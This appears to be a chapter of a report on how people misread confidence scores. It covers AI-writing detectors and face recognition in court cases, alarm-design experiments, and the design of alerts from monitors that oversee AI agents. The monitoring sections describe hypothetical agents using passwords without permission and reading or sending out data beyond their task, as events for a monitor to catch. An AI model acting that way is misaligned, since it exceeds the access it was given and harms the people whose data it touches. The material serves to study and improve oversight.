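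Training people to judge their own accuracy can help. In one series of experiments, it improved the joint performance of people and an AI and made people's reliance on the AI more rational in some respects. Cau and Spano caution that such methods don't fully solve the problem. The methods also require cases with known answers, as recalibrating a filter does.

### Should developers exaggerate a model's confidence on purpose?

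Some researchers argue that miscalibration can be useful. According to Fregosi and colleagues, a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou showed that making an AI appear more confident than it is can sometimes improve people's accuracy. This happens because people don't interpret probabilities perfectly, so an accurate score may not give them an accurate belief.

The equation for how people adjust scores shows how this could work. Suppose a user has a baseline trust of 0 and a sensitivity of 0.5. If the correct score is 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, but this user treats them as 2 to 1, or 67%. If the developer displays 94% instead, the odds are 16 to 1, and the user treats them as 4 to 1, so they arrive at the correct 80% even though the displayed score is too high.

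Exaggerating the displayed score works only if the developer knows how a particular user misreads scores. A colleague who takes 94% at face value will expect 6 errors in 100 cases when there will be 20. Users may also change how they read scores. The participants in *Learning to Trust* started with an average sensitivity below 1 and finished well above it in three of the four conditions, so an exaggeration that helped at first could soon do harm. Software that uses the displayed score to set a threshold would also set the wrong one.

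Fregosi and colleagues reply that exaggerated confidence may help in simple settings but can increase both misuse and disuse when the stakes are high or the task is demanding. Their own experiment only weakly supports this, because it used only logic puzzles and did not compare exaggerated confidence with accurate confidence. In the photo experiment, which is better evidence, raising the AI's average confidence from 70% to 80% reduced the benefit of its advice from 11.9 points to 7.2. That experiment tested only one task and one size of exaggeration, so it doesn't rule out that exaggeration helps where people badly underuse good advice.

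There is also an ethical objection. Li and colleagues warn that someone with a financial interest in a decision could adjust an AI's confidence to steer users towards choices that harm them. For instance, a company could exaggerate its filter's confidence to make moderators work faster, and the moderators could not tell from the scores. If people underuse accurate scores, a company can instead openly show them how often past verdicts with the same score were right.

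## What has happened when institutions acted on misread scores?

Universities have disciplined students, and police have arrested people for crimes they did not commit, after treating a percentage as a finding of fact. It is hard to say how much of the harm the misreading caused, because a misread score usually comes with a weak model, a bad photograph or a rule that someone ignored, and researchers cannot change the score alone as they can in an experiment. Some of the clearest records involve AI-writing detectors and face recognition, because court papers quote both the score and what someone concluded from it.

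### What an AI-writing detector's percentage means

Turnitin sells software that universities use to check essays for text written by chatbots. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* explains that the percentage at the top of a report is the share of "qualifying text" that the detector has classed as likely AI-generated. Only prose sentences in paragraphs qualify. If an essay has 1,000 words of prose and 500 words of tables, and the detector marks 400 words of the prose, the report shows 40%, although the marked words make up 27% of the document.

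A Turnitin score of 40% does not mean there is a 40% chance that a chatbot wrote the essay. It is an even poorer guide to whether the student cheated, which also depends on what the course allowed. Turnitin replaces scores from 1% to 19% with an asterisk because false positives are more common in that range, and it tells instructors not to punish a student based on the report alone.

Percentages mean different things in different AI detectors. Like Turnitin, Grammarly's *AI Detector* reports how much of a text appears AI-generated. GPTZero instead reports its confidence about the document as a whole, so "100% AI" doesn't mean that AI wrote every sentence. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* also warns people not to read a small AI percentage as the share of their document that contains AI text.

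Turnitin's share is also calculated from confidence scores. The University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin* describes how the tool gives each segment of an essay a score between 0 and 1, and highlights and counts the segments that score above 0.8. By that description, an essay whose segments all scored 0.81 would get 100%, and one whose segments all scored 0.79 would get 0%. A displayed 100% therefore doesn't mean that the detector assigned 100% confidence to any segment.

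Turnitin's early wording made the two quantities easy to confuse. The University of Southern California passed on Turnitin's explanation to its staff that when the tool reports 40% of a text as AI-generated, "we're 98% confident that is the case". An instructor could easily remember the 98% and take it as the chance that the student had used AI.

### The essay that scored 100%

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, submitted a history essay that Turnitin's AI detector scored at 100%. By Turnitin's definition, this meant the detector had marked all the qualifying prose as likely AI-generated. The professor, Micah Oelze, reported Newby for misconduct. The report treated this classification of the text as a fact about who wrote it, concluding that the essay had "been produced by artificial intelligence" (quoted by the judge, Marber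 (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*).

Newby made a similar mistake in his defence. His parents had run the essay through Grammarly's detector and another called zeroGPT, and he cited the results as "a 0% chance" that AI had written it. Grammarly's 0% is a share of the text, not a probability. Still, the results show that at least one detector was badly wrong about this essay.

Oelze gave the essay a zero. The university recorded a violation, ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. Newby sued, and in January 2026 Marber annulled the finding and told Adelphi to expunge it from his record. She did not decide who had written the essay or how accurate Turnitin is. One reason for her ruling was that Oelze had emailed Newby encouraging him to contest the finding, which Marber thought undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied him an adviser, ignored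 the results from the other two detectors and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal.

Oelze disputes that he relied on the number. He stated in court papers that 100% was the highest rating he had ever seen, but that he did not treat it as "conclusive proof" on its own, according to Newsday. The essay also seemed too advanced for a first-year student, left out required details and cited works that he had not assigned. Adelphi defended Turnitin as "reliable, accurate", Newsday reported. If Oelze's account is right, he claimed more for the score in his report than he believed.

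Another student lost an appeal a few weeks later. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that faculty at the University of Minnesota had found signs of AI use in a student's exam answers, and that the court considered the evidence for expulsion substantial. In both cases the judges examined the university's evidence or procedure, and neither ruling depended on what a detector's percentage means.

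### The prosecutor's fallacy

THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reported that Turnitin put its detector's false-positive rate at about one in every 100 human-written documents. That 1% is P(flagged | human-written), but a misconduct panel needs P(human-written | flagged). Concluding from the 1% rate that a flagged essay has a 99% chance of being AI-written is the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of treating the chance of the evidence if a person is innocent as the chance that the person is innocent given the evidence.

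Washington State University's figures show how far apart these can be. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, told instructors that the university had run 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin in the autumn of 2024, so a false-positive rate of 1% would mean almost 1,485 false flags. The table adds an assumption that the detector catches 80% of AI-written work, and varies how common such work is:

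| Share of work that is AI-written | AI-written work flagged | Human-written work flagged | Chance that flagged work is human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,188 | 1,471 | 55% |
| 5% | 5,942 | 1,411 | 19% |
| 20% | 23,768 | 1,188 | 5% |

The false-positive rate is 1% in every row. In the last row, more than a thousand students are wrongly flagged, but it would be the opposite mistake to conclude from that number that any particular flagged student is probably innocent.

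The false positive rate may also differ between students. Davis notes that some studies found more false positives among students who are neurodivergent or have English as a second language. If the rate for one group is 5% instead of 1%, the chance in the middle row that a flagged student in that group wrote the work themselves rises from 19% to 54%. An instructor who looks only at the report can't see this difference.

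Washington State cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of its hearings about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser's only evidence was a detector's result. Some of those students may have used AI, so that third is not an error rate for Turnitin. But it does show that instructors kept bringing cases on the score alone, although Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* describes the score as a single data point for an educator to weigh with other evidence.

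### What a face recognition score measures

Face recognition software turns each face into a template, a numerical code for its features. In a police search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, and the software compares it with every photograph in a gallery and returns the most similar faces. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that represents several people wrongly arrested after such searches, explains that the similarity score measures the distance between two templates. Some systems express the score as a percentage and others as a number up to 1,000, but a score of 93% doesn't mean a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same person.

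Searching a larger gallery doesn't change how similar two photographs are, but it does change the chance that the software's best match is the right person, because a larger gallery contains more strangers who happen to look like that person.

In 2018, the ACLU used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare members of Congress with a gallery of mugshots. The ACLU's *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reported 28 incorrect matches, disproportionately of people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, which was unsuitable for public safety, and that it recommended 99%, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). According to the CCTV User Group, Amazon executive Matt Wood added that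 police should treat a match as only one input among others, and described a rerun of the test at 99% with 850,000 faces.

The ACLU answered that Amazon's own advice had been different. Its staff pointed to a 2017 blog post, which Amazon wrote with a sheriff's office in Oregon, that used 85% for searching arrest photos, and to a page on Amazon's website that showed 80% for verifying users by their faces. A police officer who followed the default or the blog post would have had no reason to think the setting was too low.

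Neither 80% nor 99% was the probability that a match was correct, though Amazon's term for the figure, "confidence level", suggests it was. The mugshots probably included no members of Congress, so any match was almost certain to be wrong, whatever its score. Someone who read 80% as a probability would instead expect at least 22 of 28 such matches to be right.

### How a large gallery produces lookalikes

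The ACLU compared 535 members of Congress with 25,000 photographs, which makes about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members had one false match, a stranger reached the threshold about once in 478,000 comparisons. That sounds rare. But FACES, a system run by a sheriff's office in Florida, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and at the same rate a single search of it would return about 81 strangers:

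38,500,000 / 478,000 ≈ 81

If newer software were about 20 times better, giving a stranger a high score only once in 10 million comparisons, the search would still return about four strangers. If the gallery also contained the suspect, one of the five people returned would be the right one, and otherwise all four would be wrong. With an even chance that the suspect is in the gallery, a candidate picked at random from the list would have about a 10% chance of being the suspect. The top candidate should have a better chance, but the score alone doesn't show how much better.

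The prosecutor's fallacy is especially tempting here. An officer who hears that only one stranger in 10 million would match this well may think the odds against a mistake are 10 million to one, even though the search covered 38.5 million photographs.

### "A 93% match on facial features"

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The following account comes mainly from the ACLU's complaint on behalf of Robert Dillon, whom police arrested. His lawsuit is pending, and no court has tested its allegations.

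The Jacksonville Beach police already had a written order that described results from FACES, a face recognition system, as "strictly investigative leads", and the sheriff's office that runs FACES called it an investigative tool only. The amended complaint doesn't name the system used in this search. An earlier report, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, noted that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office uses FACES, with algorithms from Idemia.

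A sergeant at the sheriff's office ran the search, apparently on an officer's photographs of a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The investigator, Scott O'Connell, wrote in his notes that the photographs "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. He repeated the sentence in his application for an arrest warrant, where he also described Dillon as the person "identified" by face recognition. He didn't mention a list of candidates or explain the scale in either document. O'Connell presented a similarity score as an identification, though his wording doesn't prove that he took 93% for a probability.

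Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. When O'Connell telephoned, Dillon said that he had never visited the city and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, and licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county. The warrant application left all of this out, and a judge signed the warrant. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and faced months of prosecution before the state dropped the charges.

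The warrant also relied on the manager, who had picked Dillon from six photographs and said she was 100% sure. Her choice added little independent evidence, because software had selected Dillon for his resemblance to the culprit, while the police had chosen the other five faces for their resemblance to Dillon. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from such a line-up 60% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six if the witness picks any given innocent person 10% of the time, but by only 1.2 if the witness picks an innocent lookalike 50% of the time. The ACLU counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face recognition results, and in more than half of them a witness picked the lookalike from a set of photographs.

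T. K. Waters, the Jacksonville sheriff and one of the defendants, told local news that if anyone offered a face recognition hit as probable cause for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026). His office has since faced another such case. It had Jalil Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, brought to Jacksonville over a car theft after an incorrect match, and held him for nearly three months. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

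### "It says it's a 100% match"

In September 2023, face recognition software at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a visitor named Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for sleeping there. The reported score was 100%. On a similarity scale, 100% can mean only that the two face templates were as close as the scale allows.

Richard Jager, the police officer who came, read more into the software's result. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes his body-camera recording, in which he tells Killinger that the software reports a 100% match. He also suggests, correctly, that Killinger might have "a doppelgänger running around", but he arrested Killinger anyway. According to This Is Reno (2026), Killinger had shown valid identification, and police held him for about four hours. Jager later acknowledged under oath that he had received no training in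 face recognition.

A casino's list of banned people is much smaller than a police gallery, but the software checks many more faces against it. If 10,000 people walk in each day and the list has 1,000 names, the software makes 10 million comparisons a day. Even with only one false match per 10 million comparisons, it would wrongly flag about one visitor a day.

The courts gave Jager qualified immunity, which shields officials from some personal lawsuits, and Killinger's case continued against the city. In October, Burt (2026) reported in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* that the city's liability depends on how it trained its officers.

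### Would the right reading have prevented the harm?

In Reno, understanding the score probably would have changed the outcome. Jager had a valid identity document in front of him and a plausible explanation for the match, but the 100% score seems to have outweighed both. An officer who understood that 100% meant "looks very similar" would have had little reason to trust it over the document.

Dillon's case is less clear. A warrant application that described him as one of several possible lookalikes might not have persuaded the judge. But if the complaint is accurate, O'Connell also withheld evidence that pointed to someone else, and the photograph was too poor for a reliable search. Explaining the score better would not have fixed either problem. The department had a rule against relying on matches alone, but the rule didn't specify what further evidence an officer needed. Detroit and Indiana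 prohibit arrests based only on a face recognition result followed by a photo line-up, so an officer there can't count a lookalike's resemblance once in the search and again in the line-up.

A correct reading also doesn't help if someone ignores it. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives searched FACES for a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine. The software gave Willie Allen Lynch a low score, according to the ACLU, but an analyst still sent his photograph to officers as the likely seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but the courts did not give him enough information about the system to challenge it properly.

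With AI-writing detectors, a wrong classification can do as much damage as a misread percentage. If Newby wrote his own essay, Turnitin's 100% was false even when read correctly as a share of the text. Better labels also would not make the detector equally accurate for everyone. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes a student in England who told a misconduct panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language. The panel recorded this as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, partly upheld the student's complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

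The OIA has also found fault where a panel looked beyond the score. In a case described in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, the panel had engaged with the substance of a student's essay but had not properly considered the student's planning notes or point that the detector had wrongly flagged their work before. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reported that the OIA upheld the complaint and that the university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

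## Do graded alerts help operators more than a single alarm?

Graded alerts help people waste less effort on false alarms, but they have not reliably reduced the number of real events that people miss. A graded alert has several levels, each indicating a different likelihood of a real event, while a single alarm is either on or off. Most of the evidence comes from simulated control rooms and cockpits, where real events were common and people often had no information except the alert. In one experiment, people missed the fewest events with a single alarm that had a stricter threshold.

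### Why people ignore alarms

Designers of alarms for cockpits and chemical plants usually set a low threshold, because a missed fire or collision can kill people and a false alarm mostly wastes time. A low threshold catches nearly every real event, but it also produces many false alarms, so the positive predictive value (PPV) falls. After enough false alarms, operators respond more slowly or stop responding, which human-factors researchers call the cry wolf effect. Operators may then ignore real events that the low threshold was meant to help them catch.

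Air traffic controllers learn that they can usually ignore alerts, because many require no action. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, cite an estimate that 62% of alerts about possible collisions between aircraft en route required no action, as did 91% of warnings about low altitude. Nearer to airports, the shares were 44% and 61%. Some of these alerts came from software working as intended. For example, an aircraft that is descending fast can set off an altitude warning even though its pilot plans to level off at a safe height.

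In experiments that Ruskin and colleagues describe, errors by one automated aid also quickly reduced people's trust in other aids that worked perfectly. A safety filter with 13 categories might have the same problem if one category produces most of the false alarms.

### Probability matching

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) measured how people's responses to alarms depend on positive predictive value (PPV). In the first of its four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system checked about six containers of the finished product a minute. When a red light came on, they had five seconds to decide whether to rework the container, without being able to inspect it.

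The system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the PPV from 0.1 to 0.9 by changing only the base rate, which works out at about 5% faulty containers for the lowest PPV and 82% for the highest. The students knew how reliable the alarms were because they had practised on 100 containers with feedback and then seen the true figures.

By the second half of the experiment, students answered about 16% of alarms when the PPV was 0.1, and almost all when it was 0.7 or 0.9. On average, they seemed to answer alarms roughly in proportion to the PPV, a habit called probability matching. But individuals differed widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered virtually all.

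Probability matching leads to more errors than necessary when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If the PPV is p and someone answers a random share p of the alarms, the share of correct decisions is

p² + (1 − p)²

For a PPV of 0.3, this is 0.09 + 0.49, or 58%. Someone who ignored every alarm would be right 70% of the time. Ignoring alarms was therefore reasonable in this experiment, where both kinds of error were equally bad, but it would be dangerous with gas leak warnings. Where misses are much worse than false alarms and nobody can check the alarms, Manzey and colleagues recommend ordering operators to respond to every one. Airlines usually require this of pilots for collision-avoidance alerts.

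### Adding levels to the alarm

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alerts in 1988 as another way to deal with false alarms. The designer keeps the low threshold and adds one or more higher ones, so that a yellow light might mean a possible fault and a red light a probable one. (The air traffic handbook also sorts signals into levels, but by how urgently the controller must act, so a high level there doesn't mean that the danger is more likely to be real.)

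*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested 44 students in a similar simulated plant, where each was randomly given one of three alarm systems. Of 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All three systems separated faulty containers from good ones equally well, and each raised 68 alerts. They differed only in how many levels they divided those alerts into. The students again practised with feedback and learned the true PPVs, then lost two points for every wrong decision, whether they repaired a good container or let a faulty one through.

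| System | Alert | PPV | Number of alerts | Average number answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 0.43 | 68 | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 0.88 | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 0.29 | 52 | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 0.88 | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 0.50 | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 0.18 | 34 | 1 |

Students with the single alarm ignored nearly half the alerts. Those with graded alerts answered every red one, but they didn't answer more alerts overall (28 with two levels and 29 with three). They mainly used the levels to choose which alerts to answer.

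Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two alert levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from repairing fewer good containers. The number of faulty containers they let through did not fall significantly.

Graded alerts also did not leave people more time for the sums. They did in an earlier experiment with the same simulation, perhaps because people there answered 70% of single alarms instead of 55%, so graded alerts could save them more time.

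### What the ignored warnings cost

In the two-level system, about 15 of the 52 yellow alerts were for faulty containers. The students responded to 12 of the yellow alerts and had no way to tell which containers were faulty, so they would have caught three or four of those faults and missed the other 11 or 12. The table applies the same calculation to all three systems. The last column counts a missed fault as ten units of harm and an unnecessary repair as one.

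| System | Faults ignored | Good containers repaired | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 12.8 | 21.8 | 150 |
| Two levels | 11.5 | 10.5 | 126 |
| Three levels | 8.8 | 8.8 | 97 |
| Any system, if people answer every alert | 0 | 39 | 39 |

These are estimates from the average response rates. They suggest that misses may have fallen a little. With only about 15 students in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest change.

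If a missed fault is ten times as bad as a needless repair, it makes sense to answer any alert with a PPV above 1/11, or about 0.09. That includes the yellow alerts with a PPV of 0.18, which students almost never answered. Students were right to ignore those alerts in the experiment, where both errors carried equal penalties. But in a real plant, an operator who treats "less likely" as "safe to ignore" can do serious damage, and graded alerts make that mistake easier.

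### A stricter single alarm

Students with three levels answered most amber alerts and hardly any yellow ones, so Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that the students were treating the system as a single alarm with a higher threshold. If so, the third level was not what helped, and a single alarm with that threshold should work just as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this with 60 students in *Do we really need more stages?*. They compared the same three systems with a single alarm that went off only where the amber level began. The higher threshold raised the single alarm's PPV from 0.43 to 0.69, but judging by the alert counts above, it would miss six or seven of the 30 faulty containers, compared with about one at the low threshold.

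Students with the stricter alarm nevertheless let through significantly fewer faulty containers than students with any other system. They responded to almost every alarm. Students with the low-threshold alarm were alerted to nearly every fault but ignored many of the alarms, and they let through more faulty containers this way than the stricter alarm failed to catch.

The experiment also confirmed that most people didn't use all the levels. Of the 14 students with three alert levels, 10 ignored nearly all the yellow alerts, as if the light had been green. Half responded to nearly all the amber alerts, as if they had been red. Three levels still helped students separate faulty containers from good ones significantly better than the low-threshold alarm did, but two levels did not.

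Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, looked for the point where extra alert levels stop helping. Their 48 participants made more correct decisions with three or four levels than with two, but results for three and four did not differ significantly. Three levels and an all-clear therefore seem to be enough for quick decisions of this kind.

A stricter alarm may be hard to adopt because a company could be blamed for an accident the alarm missed. Zirk and colleagues consider three alert levels a good compromise for that reason. They add that a higher threshold is less risky where problems develop gradually, as in some medical monitoring, because the alarm then comes late instead of never. The same may be true of an AI agent that slowly drifts from its instructions over a long task, but it would not be true of one that leaks a password in a single step.

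### Telling pilots what is wrong or what to do

Alerts also differ in whether they describe a problem, such as ice on the wings (a status display), or recommend a response (a command display). *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment that compared the two. In a flight simulator, 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches to landing, 16 of them with ice on the wings or tail. Some pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, some had a command display and some had neither. The displays were right 70% of the time.

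Pilots without a display stalled the aircraft 30% of the time. With accurate information the figure fell to 18%, but with inaccurate information it rose to 89%. These figures combine the two displays. They imply that an aid with 70% accuracy did more harm than good overall:

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%

By the same calculation, the aid would have needed to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well with it as without it. That figure applies only to these pilots and this task, but it shows why "right more often than not" is a poor standard for advice that people tend to follow.

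Wrong information led to fewer errors with the status display than with the command display. Bragg and colleagues conclude that a command may be better in an emergency such as a stall, when the pilot must act immediately, even at the risk of a mistake. A status display may be better when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences. On a moderation screen, "suspend this account" is a command and "probable harassment" is a status. Moderators usually have more time than a pilot in a stall, and a wrongful suspension can do lasting harm, so a status seems the better default.

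### Confidence that changes from case to case

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 70% of the time can't tell when it is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether more specific information would help. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid based on a neural network. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other received continual updates on the aid's confidence.

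Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. These results support showing users a system's confidence more strongly than the experiment on predicting incomes did, where accurate scores changed people's trust but did not improve their decisions.

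Part of the difference may be that pilots could see and feel how the aircraft responded. Low confidence would give them a reason to watch for signs of a mistake, and they could then try something else. A moderator who deletes a harmless message usually sees no such sign. Ruskin and colleagues suggest that air traffic systems should also indicate their confidence, for example when warning that two aircraft are getting too close, but did not test this.

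### When people can check the alarm

People who review an AI monitor's alerts can often read the flagged message or the record of what an agent did, but the students in the alarm experiments described so far could not inspect the containers. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 80 students could check a container, which took about eight seconds and always revealed the truth.

The cry wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine out of ten alarms were false, students checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. No student whose alarms had a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3 ignored 90% of them, though many had in the first experiment. A third experiment with 60 students made each check take about 14 seconds, but the results changed little.

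Extra work had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to replace coolant in the plant's tanks. The 12 students who worked at a PPV of 0.1 ignored most alarms, and three of them ignored more than 90%. At a PPV of 0.3, checking was still the most common response. So being able to check alarms seems to protect against the cry wolf effect only while people have time to do so.

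Checking also takes time from other work. Among students with a PPV of 0.5 or less, those who could check completed about 61 orders for chemicals, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Graded alerts might save some of that time if people act on red alerts immediately and check only the yellow ones. However, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found no benefit of graded alerts over a single alarm when they made checking more burdensome.

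Acting on red alerts without checking them can also lead to errors. In the second experiment, students made the correct decision on only 87% of alarms at a PPV of 0.9, compared with 98% at a PPV of 0.1, because those with the more reliable alarms checked fewer of them. Similarly, if a company improves its filter, its reviewers may become less careful about the remaining false alarms, which could make it harder for someone whose account is wrongly flagged to get the mistake corrected.

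### Monitoring for rare events

In most of these experiments, a large share of the containers were faulty. Harmful messages are usually much rarer, which changes what each level means. Suppose a company used the alarm with three levels, with the same thresholds and the same ability to separate good cases from bad ones, to screen 10,000 messages of which 1% are harmful:

| Alert | PPV in the experiment | Alerts in 10,000 messages | Harmful messages among them | PPV with 1% harmful |
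|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 88% | 330 | 47 | 14% |
| Amber | 50% | 1,303 | 30 | 2.3% |
| Yellow | 18% | 3,980 | 20 | 0.5% |

A red alert would now be less likely to be real than the yellow alerts that students answered once in 34 times. Students' response to the stricter alarm was near-perfect, but that alarm had a PPV of 69%, so raising the threshold to the red level would not produce the same response here. To restore a PPV of 88% while still catching 47 of the 100 harmful messages, the monitor would have to reduce its false alarms from one in 35 harmless messages to about one in 1,500.

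Current guard models may fall well short of that. In the tests of guards with and without reasoning, the best setting gave a PPV of 29% when 1% of messages were unsafe. When students couldn't check yellow alerts with that PPV, they answered fewer than a quarter of them.

The ability to check alerts therefore matters more for an AI monitor than the number of alert levels, but checking takes time. At eight seconds per check, reviewing every alert in the table would take about 12.5 hours. Reviewing the red alerts would take 44 minutes and reveal 47 harmful messages. Reviewing the amber ones would take nearly three hours and reveal another 30, and reviewing the yellow ones would take almost nine hours and reveal the last 20.

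Graded alerts help here because they let reviewers start with the cases most likely to be harmful, and the PPV at each level helps them decide when to stop. But checking an AI agent's work may take much longer than eight seconds, and the record may not show whether the agent did anything wrong.

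## What should a monitor tell the person who oversees it?

A good alert names the event the monitor may have found. It also shows how often similar alerts have turned out to be real, how bad the problem would be, and where in the record to look. The overseer also needs an estimate of what the monitor misses. A raw score such as 0.93 provides none of this, but a company can work most of it out by having people check random samples of cases.

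### Replacing the score with a count

Suppose a company's monitor checks 50,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week for use of a password or access key without permission. Last week it put 400 transcripts in its top band, with an average score of 0.93. Reviewers read 100 of the 400, picked at random, and confirmed unauthorized use in 37.

The band's positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore about 37%, and the alert should show "37 of 100 checked" instead of "0.93". Like the natural frequencies described earlier, the count makes clear what the number refers to. The reviewers have to pick transcripts at random, because if they read the most alarming ones first, they would probably confirm more than 37 and overestimate the rate among the rest.

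A different 100 transcripts would have given a slightly different result, so the alert should include a 95% interval. For k confirmed cases out of n, with p = k / n and z = 1.96, a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 gives the interval

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 37 of 100, this is (0.389 ± 0.097) / 1.038, or 28% to 47%. A simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0% or 100%. If reviewers checked 20 alerts and confirmed none, the simpler formula would give a PPV of exactly 0% with no margin of error, while Wilson's formula would give 0% to 16%.

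The interval of 28% to 47% applies to the top band in future weeks, if nothing changes. For last week's 400 transcripts, the range is narrower, about 29% to 45%, because reviewers have already read a quarter of them. The best estimate is that 148 of the 400 are real, 111 of them among the 300 that nobody has read. An overseer who sees only "37 confirmed" could easily mistake that for the total.

### The other parts of the alert

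The alert should name the event in a few words, because people who see only a percentage will guess what it refers to, as the rain forecast surveys showed. "Used a password without permission" is better than "misaligned behaviour", which two reviewers could easily interpret differently.

The alert should also give the date of the sample and the versions of the monitor and the agents. The 37% can change whenever the monitor, the agents or their tasks change, so an overseer needs these details to tell whether it still applies. This recommendation rests on reasoning, since none of the experiments described so far tested whether people use such details.

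The monitor should report severity on its own scale. The company might use level 1 if the agent used a password without any further effect, level 2 if it read data outside its task, and level 3 if it changed or sent out data. The tornado experiment showed that people confuse severity with likelihood, but it didn't show that a separate scale prevents this.

The case for showing the evidence is stronger. In the simulated chemical plant, students who could check alarms largely avoided the cry wolf effect, at least while they had time to check. A monitor's alert should therefore link to the lines where the agent used the password. A long explanation written by the monitor is a poor substitute, because length can make even a wrong verdict more convincing.

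To estimate misses, reviewers also have to read transcripts that the monitor did not flag. Suppose they read a random 500 of the other 49,600 and find one unauthorised use. This suggests about 99 missed cases, but the interval runs from about 18 to 560. If the top band contains 148 real cases, the monitor may have caught anything from a fifth to nine-tenths of all real cases. Even if reviewers had found none in the 500, up to about 300 missed cases would still be plausible. Reading more transcripts would narrow the range, but even a wide range is useful because an overseer who sees no estimate may assume that the monitor catches everything.

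The finished alert for one transcript might look like this:

| Part | What the overseer sees | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Agent used a password or key without permission | Surveys show that people guess if nobody names the event |
| PPV | 37 of 100 checked (95% interval: 28% to 47%) | Experiments support showing reliability; a range did no clear harm in one |
| Sample | Random 100 of 400 alerts, 23–29 November 2026 | Reasoning |
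| Versions | Monitor 3.1, agent model 5.0 | Reasoning |
| Severity | Level 2 of 3: agent read data outside its task | Experiments show the confusion but did not test this remedy |
| Evidence | Transcript, lines 212–230 | Experiments with checkable alarms |
| Misses | 1 real case in 500 unflagged transcripts; about 18 to 560 missed in total | Reasoning |

The experiments tested these parts separately and mostly outside AI oversight, so they don't show how well the whole alert would work.

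### Passing uncertain cases on

A monitor doesn't have to decide every case. With deferral, it acts alone only when its confidence in a verdict exceeds a threshold, and it passes the other cases to a person or a stronger model. If the confidence is calibrated and the reviewer is reliable, deferring makes sense when

(1 − confidence) × harm of a wrong verdict > cost of a review

If a wrong verdict does 20 times as much harm as a review costs, the monitor should defer whenever its confidence is below 95%.

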